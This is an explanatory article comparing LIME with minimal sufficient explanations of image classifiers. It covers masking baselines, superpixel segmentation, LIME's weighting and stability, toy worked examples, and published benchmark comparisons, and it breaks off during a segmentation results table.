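# LIME and Minimal Sufficient Explanations of Image Classifiers: What Positively Relevant Pixels Show and What They Omit

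## Two questions about why an image was classified as it was

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "acoustic guitar" or "tumour". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through long chains of arithmetic on automatically tuned numbers. People can rarely tell from those numbers why a picture got its label, so researchers have developed methods that explain one decision at a time by marking the parts of the picture that led to it.

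LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and minimal sufficient explanations produce similar-looking pictures but are used to answer different questions. LIME marks the parts of an image that raise the classifier's score for a class. A minimal sufficient explanation marks a small set of pixels that would be enough for the classifier to assign the same class if the rest of the image were hidden. On a photograph of a dog, LIME may correctly mark most of the animal while a minimal sufficient explanation correctly marks only a patch of its face.

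### What a classifier returns

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. For each class it can assign, it returns a number called the *classifier score*, which is usually a probability. The class with the highest score is the *predicted class*.

The highest-scoring class need not have a high score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network scored "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21, which left 0.23 for all the other classes together. The prediction was therefore wrong, with a score 0.08 above that of the correct class. Each class has its own score and can have its own explanation, so a user can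 ask which parts of the picture raised the score for "Labrador" as well as which parts raised it for "electric guitar".

People who need an explanation often cannot inspect the classifier's internals. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that many networks are proprietary, especially in healthcare. With *black-box access*, a user can submit images and see the outputs, but not the network's architecture, internal values or gradients (the rates at which scores change as pixel values change). Some systems return only the predicted class, without scores. That is sufficient for testing whether certain pixels are enough for a class. LIME, however, fits its model to scores. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the score to be a yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, but LIME then misses any change too small to flip the answer.

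### Hiding part of a picture

With black-box access, the experiment open to a user is to change the picture and submit it again. Both methods do this by *masking*, which means hiding pixels by replacing their values. A network needs a value for every pixel and cannot take a picture with a hole in it, so something has to fill the gap. The *baseline* is whatever fills it; *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses "masking value" as another name for the same thing. If a switch z is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, the pixel's value in the altered picture is

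z × original value + (1 − z) × baseline value.

Hidden pixels can be replaced with many different baselines. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed them out. By default, LIME fills each hidden patch with that patch's mean colour, though the user can choose a fixed colour instead (Garreau and Mardaoui, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, 2021). Grey is convenient because engineers usually subtract the average training image from a picture before the network receives it. That average is close to grey, so a grey pixel becomes roughly zero (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) lets the baseline differ from pixel to pixel, so a second photograph can fill in the hidden pixels.

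None of these fillings is neutral. Real objects such as cars and houses have black or grey parts, so a network may well treat a black rectangle as evidence of something. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example from remote sensing in which blacking out a rectangle that covered part of the farmland in an image raised the model's score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the pixels black, the score was still 0.38. If we took black to mean "absent", we would conclude that the hidden farmland had counted against the class.

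Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave a network images made entirely of the baseline. An image without information should get nearly equal scores in every class, but with most of the baselines they tried, the network still classified the image confidently. They also found a trade-off among the usual baselines, since those that removed information well produced images unlike anything in the network's training, while those that kept the image familiar left information in.

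A baseline can also hide too little if the replacement colour is close to the original or if the outline of the hidden patch reveals its content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested LIME on a photograph of a band-aid with eight replacement colours, including black, the patch's mean colour and colours taken from neighbouring patches. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important part of the picture with any of them.

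A possible remedy is inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with plausible content. Mucsányi and colleagues consider it the most promising approach, and the inpainting-based method in *Inpainting Insights* did find the band-aid. Picard and colleagues are less hopeful because the inpainting baseline they tested did not avoid the trade-off either. The dispute remains open, and a finding that part of a picture mattered still means only that it mattered compared with a particular baseline.

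### Regions

An image has too many possible pixel masks to test them all. Even a 256-pixel image, far smaller than an ordinary photograph, has 2^256. LIME therefore works with *regions*, usually called superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels that it switches on or off as a unit. By default, the quickshift algorithm groups pixels into regions by colour and position, with each pixel in exactly one region. One photograph in Garreau and Mardaoui has 72 regions, and around 100 is common. Even 72 regions allow about 4.7 × 10^21 masks, so LIME tries only a random sample.

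Regions make the result easier to read, because a person can recognise an ear or a fretboard but can make little of scattered single pixels. However, LIME cannot mark anything finer than a region. If the regions are too large or cut across the object in the wrong places, the explanation includes pixels that had no influence, a weakness that Chockler and colleagues stress. Their search for sufficient pixels does not use predefined regions and can narrow down to patches of a few pixels.

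Some decisions cannot be explained in terms of image regions. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Because the sepia covers the whole image, switching patches on and off will not show that the model relies on it.

### What raises the score, and what would be enough

A user can ask which parts of a classified image raise the score for its assigned class. To answer this, LIME runs the classifier on many partly masked copies of the image, fits a linear model to the scores, and uses that model to give each region a weight. It then highlights the regions with positive weights.

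The same user can also ask which few parts of the image would have been enough on their own. To answer this, the method looks for a set of pixels that keeps the predicted class when everything else is masked, but no longer does if any part of the set is masked too.

The two questions can have different answers, as an example without images shows. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have applied before, have good grades or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. All three facts in his favour helped him, but passing the exam together with either the earlier application or the work experience would have been enough to admit him, whatever else is true of him. An explanation that names only one of these pairs is correct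 but omits a fact that also counted in his favour, while one that lists all three facts is also correct but doesn't show that two would have been enough.

LIME dates from 2016. The idea of a sufficient reason is older and comes from logic, where a prime implicant is a minimal combination of conditions that guarantees an outcome. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) applied this idea to classifiers' decisions. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) instead started from the theory of actual causation, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to define when one particular event caused another. Sufficient reasons can be very small. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) shows an image decision with a sufficient reason of 3 pixels out of 256.

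People generally want either kind of explanation so they can decide whether to trust a prediction, find out what is wrong with a model, or learn what separates two classes. In the guitar picture, LIME traced the "electric guitar" score to the fretboard, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people find faults, using a wolf-or-husky classifier they had deliberately trained to rely on snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and 3 afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The effect is large, although the sample is small and the fault was a glaring one.

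### A dog in four regions

A toy example is small enough to work through by hand. Take a photograph of a dog with four regions: head, body, legs and background. A classifier says "dog" if the head is visible, or if the body and the legs are both visible. Write h, b and l for the head, body and legs, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when masked. The score for "dog" is then

f = max(h, b × l),

which is 1 for "dog" and 0 for anything else. The background does not enter the formula. Four regions allow 16 masks, and because the answer is the same with the background visible or masked, eight rows cover them all.

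| Head | Body | Legs | Score for "dog", with or without the background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| visible | visible | visible | 1 |
| visible | visible | masked | 1 |
| visible | masked | visible | 1 |
| visible | masked | masked | 1 |
| masked | visible | visible | 1 |
| masked | visible | masked | 0 |
| masked | masked | visible | 0 |
| masked | masked | masked | 0 |

The answer is "dog" for 10 of the 16 masks.

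Hiding regions one at a time is the most natural way to find out which ones matter, but it doesn't reveal them here. With the head hidden, the classifier still answers "dog" from the body and legs. With the body or the legs hidden, it still answers "dog" from the head. Hiding the background makes no difference either. Because the score stays at 1 in all four trials, a user who stopped there would conclude that no part of the dog contributed to the answer.

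Removing one feature at a time can miss features that matter, because another feature may be enough to produce the same result. Chockler and Halpern use the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. The forest still burns if either match is removed, so testing each match separately identifies neither as a cause. Halpern's definition instead counts the two matches together as the cause. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on text classifiers, a procedure that removed one feature at a time did substantially worse than LIME at recovering the features that decision trees used, because a single removal often changed nothing. LIME and the sufficiency methods avoid this problem by masking several regions at once.

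The toy classifier is simpler than a real one. A hidden region contributes nothing to its score, and a fully masked picture scores 0, whereas Picard and colleagues' networks assigned classes to images that contained only the baseline. Its scores are all or nothing, while a real network might return 0.7 for the head alone and 0.4 for the body and legs. Uncovering more of the picture never changes its answer from "dog" to something else, but this can happen with a real network. When Kelly and Chockler took a set of pixels that was sufficient for "ladybug" and added a few more from the same photograph, the classification changed to "newt".

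## How LIME assigns a weight to each region

LIME estimates each region's weight from the classifier's scores on a random sample of masked copies of the image. The photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments had 60 regions on average, so LIME had to estimate about 60 weights per run.

### From a photograph to highlighted regions

The standard LIME software library first uses quickshift to segment the photograph into d regions. It then makes 1,000 copies and leaves one intact. In each of the others, every region independently has a 50% chance of being filled with its mean colour and otherwise stays visible.

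The classifier scores every copy, and the same copies can be used to explain several classes. According to LIME's documentation, the library by default fits a separate model for each of the five top-scoring classes.

Some copies resemble the photograph more than others, and the library gives each one a closeness factor between 0 and 1. For a copy that hides s of the d regions,

distance = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

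closeness = exp(−distance² / (2ν²)).

The first line is the cosine distance between the copy's row of switches and a row of ones. The *kernel width* ν, 0.25 by default, sets how fast closeness falls as distance grows. An intact copy has a distance of 0 and a closeness of 1. The distance depends only on how many regions are hidden, so a copy missing the dog's face is as close to the original as a copy missing a sliver of sky.

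Next comes the local surrogate, a linear formula that imitates the classifier on these copies:

predicted score = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d.

Here z_j is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is masked, w_j is the region's weight, and w₀ is the surrogate's prediction for a fully masked picture. The library chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ closeness × (score − predicted score)² + λ × (w₁² + … + w_d²),

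where the sum runs over all the copies. A miss on a lightly masked copy costs more than an equal miss on a heavily masked one. The last term makes this a *ridge regression*: it pulls the weights towards zero, which keeps them from growing wildly when the copies leave them poorly determined. With the default λ of 1 it hardly matters. Given 1,000 copies and a typical closeness of 0.5, it shrinks the weights by less than 1%, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

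Finally, the library highlights the regions with the largest positive weights, usually five. A user can also ask for the regions with negative weights, which lowered the score.

### The 2016 method and the library

Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME more broadly than this recipe. Their explanation of an image is whichever model g, out of a chosen family of simple models, minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

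In this formula, f is the classifier's score for the class, π measures how close an input is to the image, and L measures unfaithfulness, or how badly g imitates f near the image. Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Without Ω, the most faithful g could be as hard to understand as the classifier itself.

For images, the LIME paper uses linear models with at most ten non-zero weights. Because there are about 75 billion ways to pick ten regions out of 60, it uses an approximation called K-Lasso. K-Lasso picks the ten regions with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and then fits their weights with ordinary least squares. The LIME library's defaults differ from the paper at almost every step.

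| Step | 2016 paper | Library defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Choice of visible regions | a random number of regions, drawn at random | a fair coin toss for each region |
| Baseline | grey | the region's mean colour |
| Distance | L2 (straight-line) distance | cosine distance, kernel width 0.25 |
| Fit | K-Lasso with ten regions | ridge regression on all regions |
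| Display | the positive regions among the ten | usually the top five positive regions |

Ridge regression keeps every region in the model, so the number of regions with positive weights is no longer limited to ten. How much of the image is highlighted depends on the display setting.

Other packages use different defaults. DIANNA, an open-source wrapper around the LIME library, uses 5,000 copies and a kernel width of 25, which gives every copy a closeness above 0.999. The toolbox from DEEL, a research project on dependable AI, uses 150 copies, Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 45. Because the defaults differ, an article that reports "LIME with default settings" does not specify its method unless it also names the software.

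### How local the explanation is

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explanation to match the classifier's behaviour in the vicinity of the image. The library's defaults make that vicinity very wide. If a fair coin toss decides whether to hide each of 60 regions, a typical copy has about 30 hidden. Its distance from the original is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, and its closeness is about 0.5. About 97% of copies have between 22 and 38 hidden regions, and their closeness ranges from 0.72 down to 0.29. Weighting by closeness therefore favours lightly masked copies only mildly, lowering the average number of hidden regions from 30 to about 29.

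LIME almost never generates copies that look much like the photograph. Only about one random copy in 15,000 hides 15 or fewer of 60 regions, so most runs contain no such copy apart from the intact original. In effect, the surrogate describes how the classifier treats half-masked images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that, measured in pixel values, a typical LIME sample is about 70% as far from the photograph as an all-zero image is. The 2016 sampling scheme produced more copies close to the photograph because it also drew the number of visible regions at random. With 60 regions, roughly a quarter of its copies would hide fewer than 15.

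A narrower kernel does not solve the problem, because it only reweights the copies that the coin tosses produced. At a width of 0.05, a copy that hides 22 regions counts almost 7,000 times as much as one that hides 30. LIME then has to estimate 60 weights from a handful of unusually intact copies, and that handful changes from run to run.

It is not clear that users should want a strictly local explanation. In the toy example, hiding any single region left the answer at "dog", so a surrogate fitted only to copies with at most one hidden region would give every region a weight of zero. The default weight measures how much a region adds on average when about half of the others are hidden, which can differ a lot from how much the score would drop if only that region were hidden.

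### What the weights settle to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for any classifier with bounded scores, the weights from the unpenalised fit converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they give an explicit formula for those values. Their bound on the number of copies needed is far too loose to be useful in practice. It grows with d^7 and with e^(4/ν²), which comes to more than 10^40 copies at 60 regions and the default kernel width. Convergence can be much quicker than this. In their tests on handwritten digits with simple artificial classifiers, runs of 1,000 copies gave weights close to the predicted ones.

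The formula becomes readable when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. The weight of region j is then

w_j = 2 × (mean score with region j visible − mean score over all copies).

Since half the copies show the region, this equals the mean score with the region visible minus the mean score with it hidden. For the head of the toy dog, the first mean is 1, because the classifier outputs "dog" whenever the head is visible. The second is 0.25, because only two of the eight masks without the head leave both body and legs visible, so the head's weight is 0.75. Default LIME uses a narrower kernel, but the closeness factors computed above vary only mildly, which suggests that this limit is a reasonable guide to its behaviour.

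For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds up the results, the weights are exact at any kernel width:

w_j = sum, over the pixels in region j, of coefficient × (original value − baseline value).

LIME gives a region zero weight if the region already has the baseline's colour, however large the model's coefficients are there. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this on a handwritten digit, where LIME with a black baseline gave a black region zero weight even though the model had its largest coefficients there.

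The default baseline, which fills a region with its mean colour, can miss an important region in a less obvious way. Suppose a linear model has the same coefficient for every pixel in a region, so that it responds to the region's total brightness. This fill leaves the total, and therefore the score, unchanged. LIME then gives the region a weight of exactly zero, even if the region accounts for most of the score.

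Garreau and Mardaoui also showed that if a score is the sum of two functions, each region's weight is the sum of its weights for those functions, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty. So if an engineer averages the scores of two networks, the explanation of the averaged score is the average of the two networks' explanations. Likewise, a region's weight for the difference between two class scores is the difference between its weights for those classes.

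A trained network may still behave almost linearly between the photograph and the baseline. To see how far this holds, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with *integrated gradients*, which averages each pixel's gradient along a straight path from the photograph to the baseline and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's original and baseline values. They added up the results within each region and compared the top five regions with LIME's top five using the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

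| Network | Images | Top-five overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | full-size photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | full-size photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | full-size photographs | 0.35 |

Each row covers 1,000 images. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three regions out of five, whereas a random list would score about 0.05. The linear account describes LIME almost perfectly for a very simple network, but only roughly for the kind of network people want explained. It fails completely for classifiers such as random forests, whose gradient is zero everywhere.

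### How well the surrogate fits

A linear surrogate can converge to stable weights and still approximate the classifier poorly. For example, if a classifier scores 1 when either of two regions is visible and 0 when both are masked, the best linear fit with all four masks weighted equally is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. This fit predicts 0.25 for the fully masked picture instead of 0, and 1.25 for the intact picture instead of 1. More sampling won't improve the fit, because no linear formula can express "either one is enough".

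Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the image. They suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled copies and showing the estimate to the user. The library's fitting routine returns such an estimate, R², the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate accounts for. It is 0.67 in the two-region example, and a perfect fit would be 1. The routine also returns the surrogate's prediction for the intact image, which a user can compare with the classifier's actual score. The highlighted picture shows neither number, so a user cannot judge the fit from the picture alone.

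### Why two runs can disagree

LIME's random copies differ from run to run, and so do its weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) identifies instability as the most frequent criticism in the literature on LIME.

Ordinary regression theory can roughly estimate how much the weights vary between runs. If all n copies count equally and the surrogate's error in predicting the score is typically e, the standard error of each weight is about 2e/√n. With a typical error of 0.2 and 1,000 copies, the standard error is about 0.013. A region with a weight of 0.2 will stay near the top in every run, while regions whose weights differ by 0.01 will often swap places. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies.

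Noise matters most near zero, where a region with no real influence will get a positive weight in about half of all runs. Counting every region above zero as relevant therefore includes irrelevant regions, and which ones changes from run to run. Showing only the top five regions avoids most of this problem, provided that at least five have a clear influence. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, relays the related point that sorting regions into positive and negative at a fixed threshold can itself make explanations unstable.

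Published measurements of LIME's stability on images differ widely. *Inpainting Insights* reports ten runs of default LIME on each of 100 photographs, with InceptionV3 as the classifier. The rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.889, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Tan and colleagues used ResNet18 and 100 photographs, and found that the top 20 regions from different random seeds had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. They also reported an R² close to zero.

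The kernel probably accounts for much of the gap. Tan and colleagues' formula bases closeness on the number of hidden regions. At a width of 0.25, a copy with 10 of 20 regions hidden gets a closeness of about 10^−70 from their formula and 0.5 from the cosine formula. Values as small as 10^−70 let the ridge penalty outweigh the data and push all the weights towards zero. Their diagnosis is right for that kernel, but the overlap of 0.4 is not a measurement of the library's cosine default.

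The number of regions also matters, because each one adds a weight to estimate. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The rank correlation between repeated runs averaged 0.432 with quickshift regions and 0.975 with a plain four-by-four grid. They also changed other settings, using a black baseline, Euclidean distance and no ridge penalty, so the absolute figures may not apply to default LIME. Within the study, segmentations with more regions still consistently needed more copies before the rankings settled.

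LIME's weights can also vary with the random seed used for segmentation and the choice of kernel width. The library picks the seed at random unless the user fixes it, and the test in *Inpainting Insights* held it constant. *Regional Explanations* (2026) shows on a table of German credit records that a slight change in kernel width can alter LIME's weights considerably. In practice, nobody knows the true local importance, so the width can't be tuned to match it.

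An explanation can agree closely between runs and still be wrong. Default LIME was the most stable of the three methods in *Inpainting Insights*, but it did not rank the band-aid first in the band-aid photograph. The inpainting method that ranked it first was slightly less stable, at 0.852.

### Repairs

Running LIME with more copies, or running it many times and combining the results, reduces the noise without changing the method, but takes more computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to produce a single explanation of the Inception network. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, groups the method's problems into locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency, and notes that progress on one can make another worse.

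Several groups have changed how LIME picks its samples. *Green LIME* chooses them using the statistical theory of experimental design instead of at random, so that each query to the classifier yields more information. *ABLE* (2025) builds the local model from pairs of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to change the classifier's answer, instead of from a random neighbourhood.

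One version of Tan and colleagues' method accounts for closeness to the original image during sampling, whereas LIME hides each region with probability 1/2 and then gives distant copies less weight. Their version hides each region with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. As the number of copies grows, the region weights approach those LIME would give with their kernel. They report stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies, but stability is a weak test here. At σ = 0.25, the probability of hiding a region is about one in nine million, so a whole run on a 60-region photograph would almost certainly consist of intact copies. The result would be repeatable but would contain no information about any region. At σ = 1, the probability is 0.27, so the copies vary enough to provide information about the regions.

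Another version adds random noise to the pixels instead of hiding regions. It needs no baseline, but it measures the effect of slightly disturbing a region rather than removing it. In a small test, ten people rated how well explanations helped them understand wrong predictions, giving Tan and colleagues' method an average of 3.42 out of 5 and LIME 2.33. For correct predictions, ten people rated how well the explanations matched their intuition, and the averages were closer, at 3.37 for Tan and colleagues' method and 2.96 for LIME.

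Better sampling cannot help where a weighted sum is unable to match the classifier's behavior. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that most work on LIME has focused on the choice of surrogate, and it proposes a tree-based one. A tree can represent a rule such as "the head, or else the body and the legs together", which a weighted sum cannot. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its non-linear surrogate imitated three kinds of classifier with smaller and less variable errors than LIME. Those tests used tabular data on subjects such as diabetes and wine, so they don't show how much a non-linear surrogate would help with images. A more flexible surrogate also lacks the single number per region that makes LIME's output easy to draw on a picture.

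Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, keep the linear formula but require it to give exactly the classifier's score for the input being explained, which rules out the 1.25 in the two-region example. They judge an explanation by its *relevance error*, the average distance between the classifier's output for the original input and its outputs for other inputs to which the linear formula assigns the same total. On benchmarks without images, their method had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. More sampling brings LIME closer to its best-fitting linear formula, but that formula may not give the classifier's score for the input being explained.

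## Why LIME tends to mark the whole object

LIME often gives positive weights to most of an object, even when the classifier could recognise the object from one part of it. This happens partly because each weight is an average over many maskings, LIME colours in whole regions, it doesn't search for a smaller set to display, and the score it approximates can keep rising after the predicted class is already determined.

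### A weight is an average over many maskings

In the wide-kernel limit, a region's weight is the average change in the score when that region goes from hidden to visible, taken over every combination of the other regions. The toy dog example has four regions, so each average covers the eight combinations of the other three.

Revealing the head changes the score from 0 to 1 in six of the eight combinations, which gives the weight of 0.75 calculated earlier. Revealing the body changes the score only when the head is hidden and the legs are visible. That happens in two of the eight, so the body's weight is 0.25. The legs get 0.25 for the same reason, and the background gets 0.

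LIME therefore marks the whole dog, although the head alone is enough for the answer "dog". The body and legs get their weights entirely from copies of the image in which the head is hidden. The weights also don't show which combinations of parts are enough. The surrogate predicts 0.75 for the head alone and 0.5 for the body and legs together, but the classifier's score is 1 in both cases.

The result does not depend on the wide kernel, or even on LIME. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) lists several other ways to summarise a region's effect over many maskings. The equal-weight average used above is the Banzhaf value. The better-known Shapley value, which the explanation method SHAP estimates, averages the region's effect within each group of combinations that have the same number of visible regions, then averages across the groups. The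 numbers for the toy dog, without LIME's small ridge penalty, are as follows.

| Region | LIME, wide kernel | LIME, default kernel width | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Body | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Legs | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Background | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

All three columns mark the whole dog. A region gets a positive wide-kernel weight if revealing it raises the score in at least one combination and never lowers it. With real networks, revealing a region can raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others, and these effects may cancel. For example, a region that adds 0.3 in a quarter of the combinations and subtracts 0.1 in the rest has a weight of zero.

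### A shape spread over several regions

Garreau and Mardaoui calculated LIME's weights for a shape detector, an artificial classifier that returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold and 0 otherwise. With a black baseline, hiding any part of the shape makes the detector return 0. If the whole shape lies inside one region, that region gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0.

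If the shape is spread over p regions, each of them gets a weight of about

1 / 2^(p − 1)

when the kernel is wide. Revealing one of these regions changes the score only if the other p − 1 are all visible, and that is true of one combination in 2^(p − 1). Two regions get 0.5 each, three get 0.25 and four get 0.125. It makes no difference how much of the shape each region contains. If 99% of the shape falls in one region and a sliver crosses into the next, both get 0.5, and LIME colours in both.

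The weights are the same for a classifier whose score is 1 when at least one of p regions is visible. Revealing a region then changes the score only if the other p − 1 are all hidden, which is true of one combination in 2^(p − 1). So four regions with weights of 0.125 could mean that the classifier needs all four or that any one of them is enough. LIME marks the same four regions in both cases, while the smallest sufficient set has four regions in the first case and one in the second.

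The formula also implies that LIME can miss a shape entirely. If the shape spans ten regions, each region's weight is about 0.002, and only one random copy in 1,024 shows the whole shape. A default run of 1,000 copies would contain about one such copy besides the intact original, so sampling noise would be about as large as the weights.

### LIME colours in whole regions

Quickshift segments the image without any information about what the classifier uses. If a classifier relies on a dog's eye, LIME marks the whole region that contains the eye, and that region may extend across the face.

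In an extreme case, the segmentation puts the entire object into one region. If the toy dog's head, body and legs form a single region, that region's weight is 1. LIME can then mark either the whole dog or none of it, even if the classifier needs only a small part.

### The display involves no search for a smaller set

The toy dog has only three positive regions, so LIME's usual display of five includes all three. To learn that the head alone is enough, a user would have to submit a picture with everything else hidden. One in eight of the masks LIME already samples produces a picture that shows the head without the body or legs, but the fit combines the scores of these pictures with those of all the others.

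Displaying a fixed number of regions can also produce the opposite error. If an object covers 30 of 60 regions and all 30 have positive weights, the default display shows only a sixth of them. A user who wants to see everything that raised the score has to ask for all the positive regions, including some that are positive only by chance. Researchers also use different cut-offs. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, display at most three regions, and only those whose weights exceed the average by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

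### The score can rise after the class is settled

LIME imitates the score for a class, and that score can go on rising after the class has already won. Take a different dog classifier, whose score is

0.6h + 0.2b + 0.1l.

Because the formula is linear, LIME recovers the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at any kernel width. If the scores are probabilities, a class that scores above 0.5 is the predicted class, so the head alone is enough to determine the prediction. The body still gets a weight of 0.2 because adding it raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8.

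Suppose that another class wins whenever the head is hidden. If LIME received only a yes or no for whether the predicted class is dog, that score would depend on the head alone, and LIME would give the head a weight of 1 and the other regions 0. The larger marking in this example therefore comes entirely from the graded score. The first toy dog already had a yes-or-no score, so its larger marking came from averaging.

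Even a low winning score can be well above what the class needs to win. In the guitar picture from the LIME paper, "electric guitar" won with 0.32 against 0.24 for the runner-up. If no other class rose above 0.24, a masked copy that scored 0.25 for "electric guitar" would get the same answer as the full picture. LIME would still give positive weights to the regions that raise the score from 0.25 to 0.32.

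### What changes when the regions change

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared segmentation methods on microscope images of malaria-infected blood cells. The researchers picked 100 images with a single visible sign of infection, of which their network classified 85 correctly. For each of the 85, they compared LIME's top region with an area people had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard index (shared area divided by combined area).

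| Segmentation method | Mean Jaccard index |
| --- | --- |
| Quickshift, LIME's standard settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb, which groups pixels by colour differences and gives very uneven sizes | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC, which clusters pixels into compact patches | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed, which grows small, even patches from seed points | 0.98 |

The network was the same throughout, so the differences come from the regions. However, Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except standard Quickshift to maximise this same index, which favours the tuned methods. The top scores are also surprisingly high for hand-marked areas, and Compact Watershed's standard deviation is only 0.006. The index would produce such numbers if it also counted agreement on unmarked pixels, but the published description does not make clear whether it did. The human markings show where the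 infection is, but the network may have used other parts of the image. Schallner and colleagues expect Compact Watershed to do worse on large, uneven features.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested explanations on the networks themselves instead of relying on human markings. They tried more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each explanation, they hid the image step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. If the explanation is good, the network's score should stay high when the least important pixels are hidden first and fall sharply when the most important are hidden first. They measured quality as the difference between the average scores from the two runs.

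Replacing a square grid with SLIC raised LIME's average from 15.0% to 17.4%. Softening the mask edges so that pixels within a region could have different values raised it to 18.2%. The formula for turning scores into weights made less difference. With SLIC and softened masks, SHAP reached 18.3% and RISE, which uses the average score when a region is visible, reached 18.8%.

The choice of maskings mattered most. With LIME's formula, hiding one region at a time gave 13.3%, while thousands of random masks gave 25.8%. So the averaging that leads LIME to mark redundant parts also seems to make its ranking much better. Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows whether their measure reflects how useful an explanation is to people. The measure also depends only on the order of the pixels, so an explanation scores no higher for stopping at a small sufficient part.

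Colour-based regions can also hide a small but decisive part of an image. Telnoff and colleagues studied a document classifier that often relied on printed identification codes, a known shortcut in its training data. When they drew regions around blocks of text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. When they used SLIC regions instead, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

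Telnoff and colleagues suggest that SLIC merged the codes with the surrounding background, which diluted their weights. Garreau and Mardaoui's result casts some doubt on this, because a region that contains all of a decisive shape gets a weight of 1 no matter how much else it contains. The same pattern could arise if SLIC split the code between regions, which would lower its weights, or if there were many regions, because the added noise would make the code's rank less reliable.

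### Regions drawn to match objects

Several newer variants of LIME replace colour-based regions with regions that match things people recognise. Knab and colleagues' variant, DSEG-LIME, uses Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained on a large image collection to outline objects and their parts. SAM tends to outline a known object as a single region. In one DSEG-LIME example, an entire airliner is one region, so LIME marks all of it.

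The evaluation of DSEG-LIME compared it with four conventional segmentations on 100 ImageNet photographs, with the others adjusted to produce a similar number of regions, about 21 per image. One test kept only the marked regions and counted the photographs whose predicted class stayed the same. Another hid the marked regions and counted those whose predicted class changed. In a separate study, 87 people rated explanations of 20 of the photographs on a scale from 1 to 5.

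| Segmentation | Class kept with only the marked regions | Class changed with the marked regions hidden | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSEG-LIME (SAM) | 77 | 72 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 2.59 |

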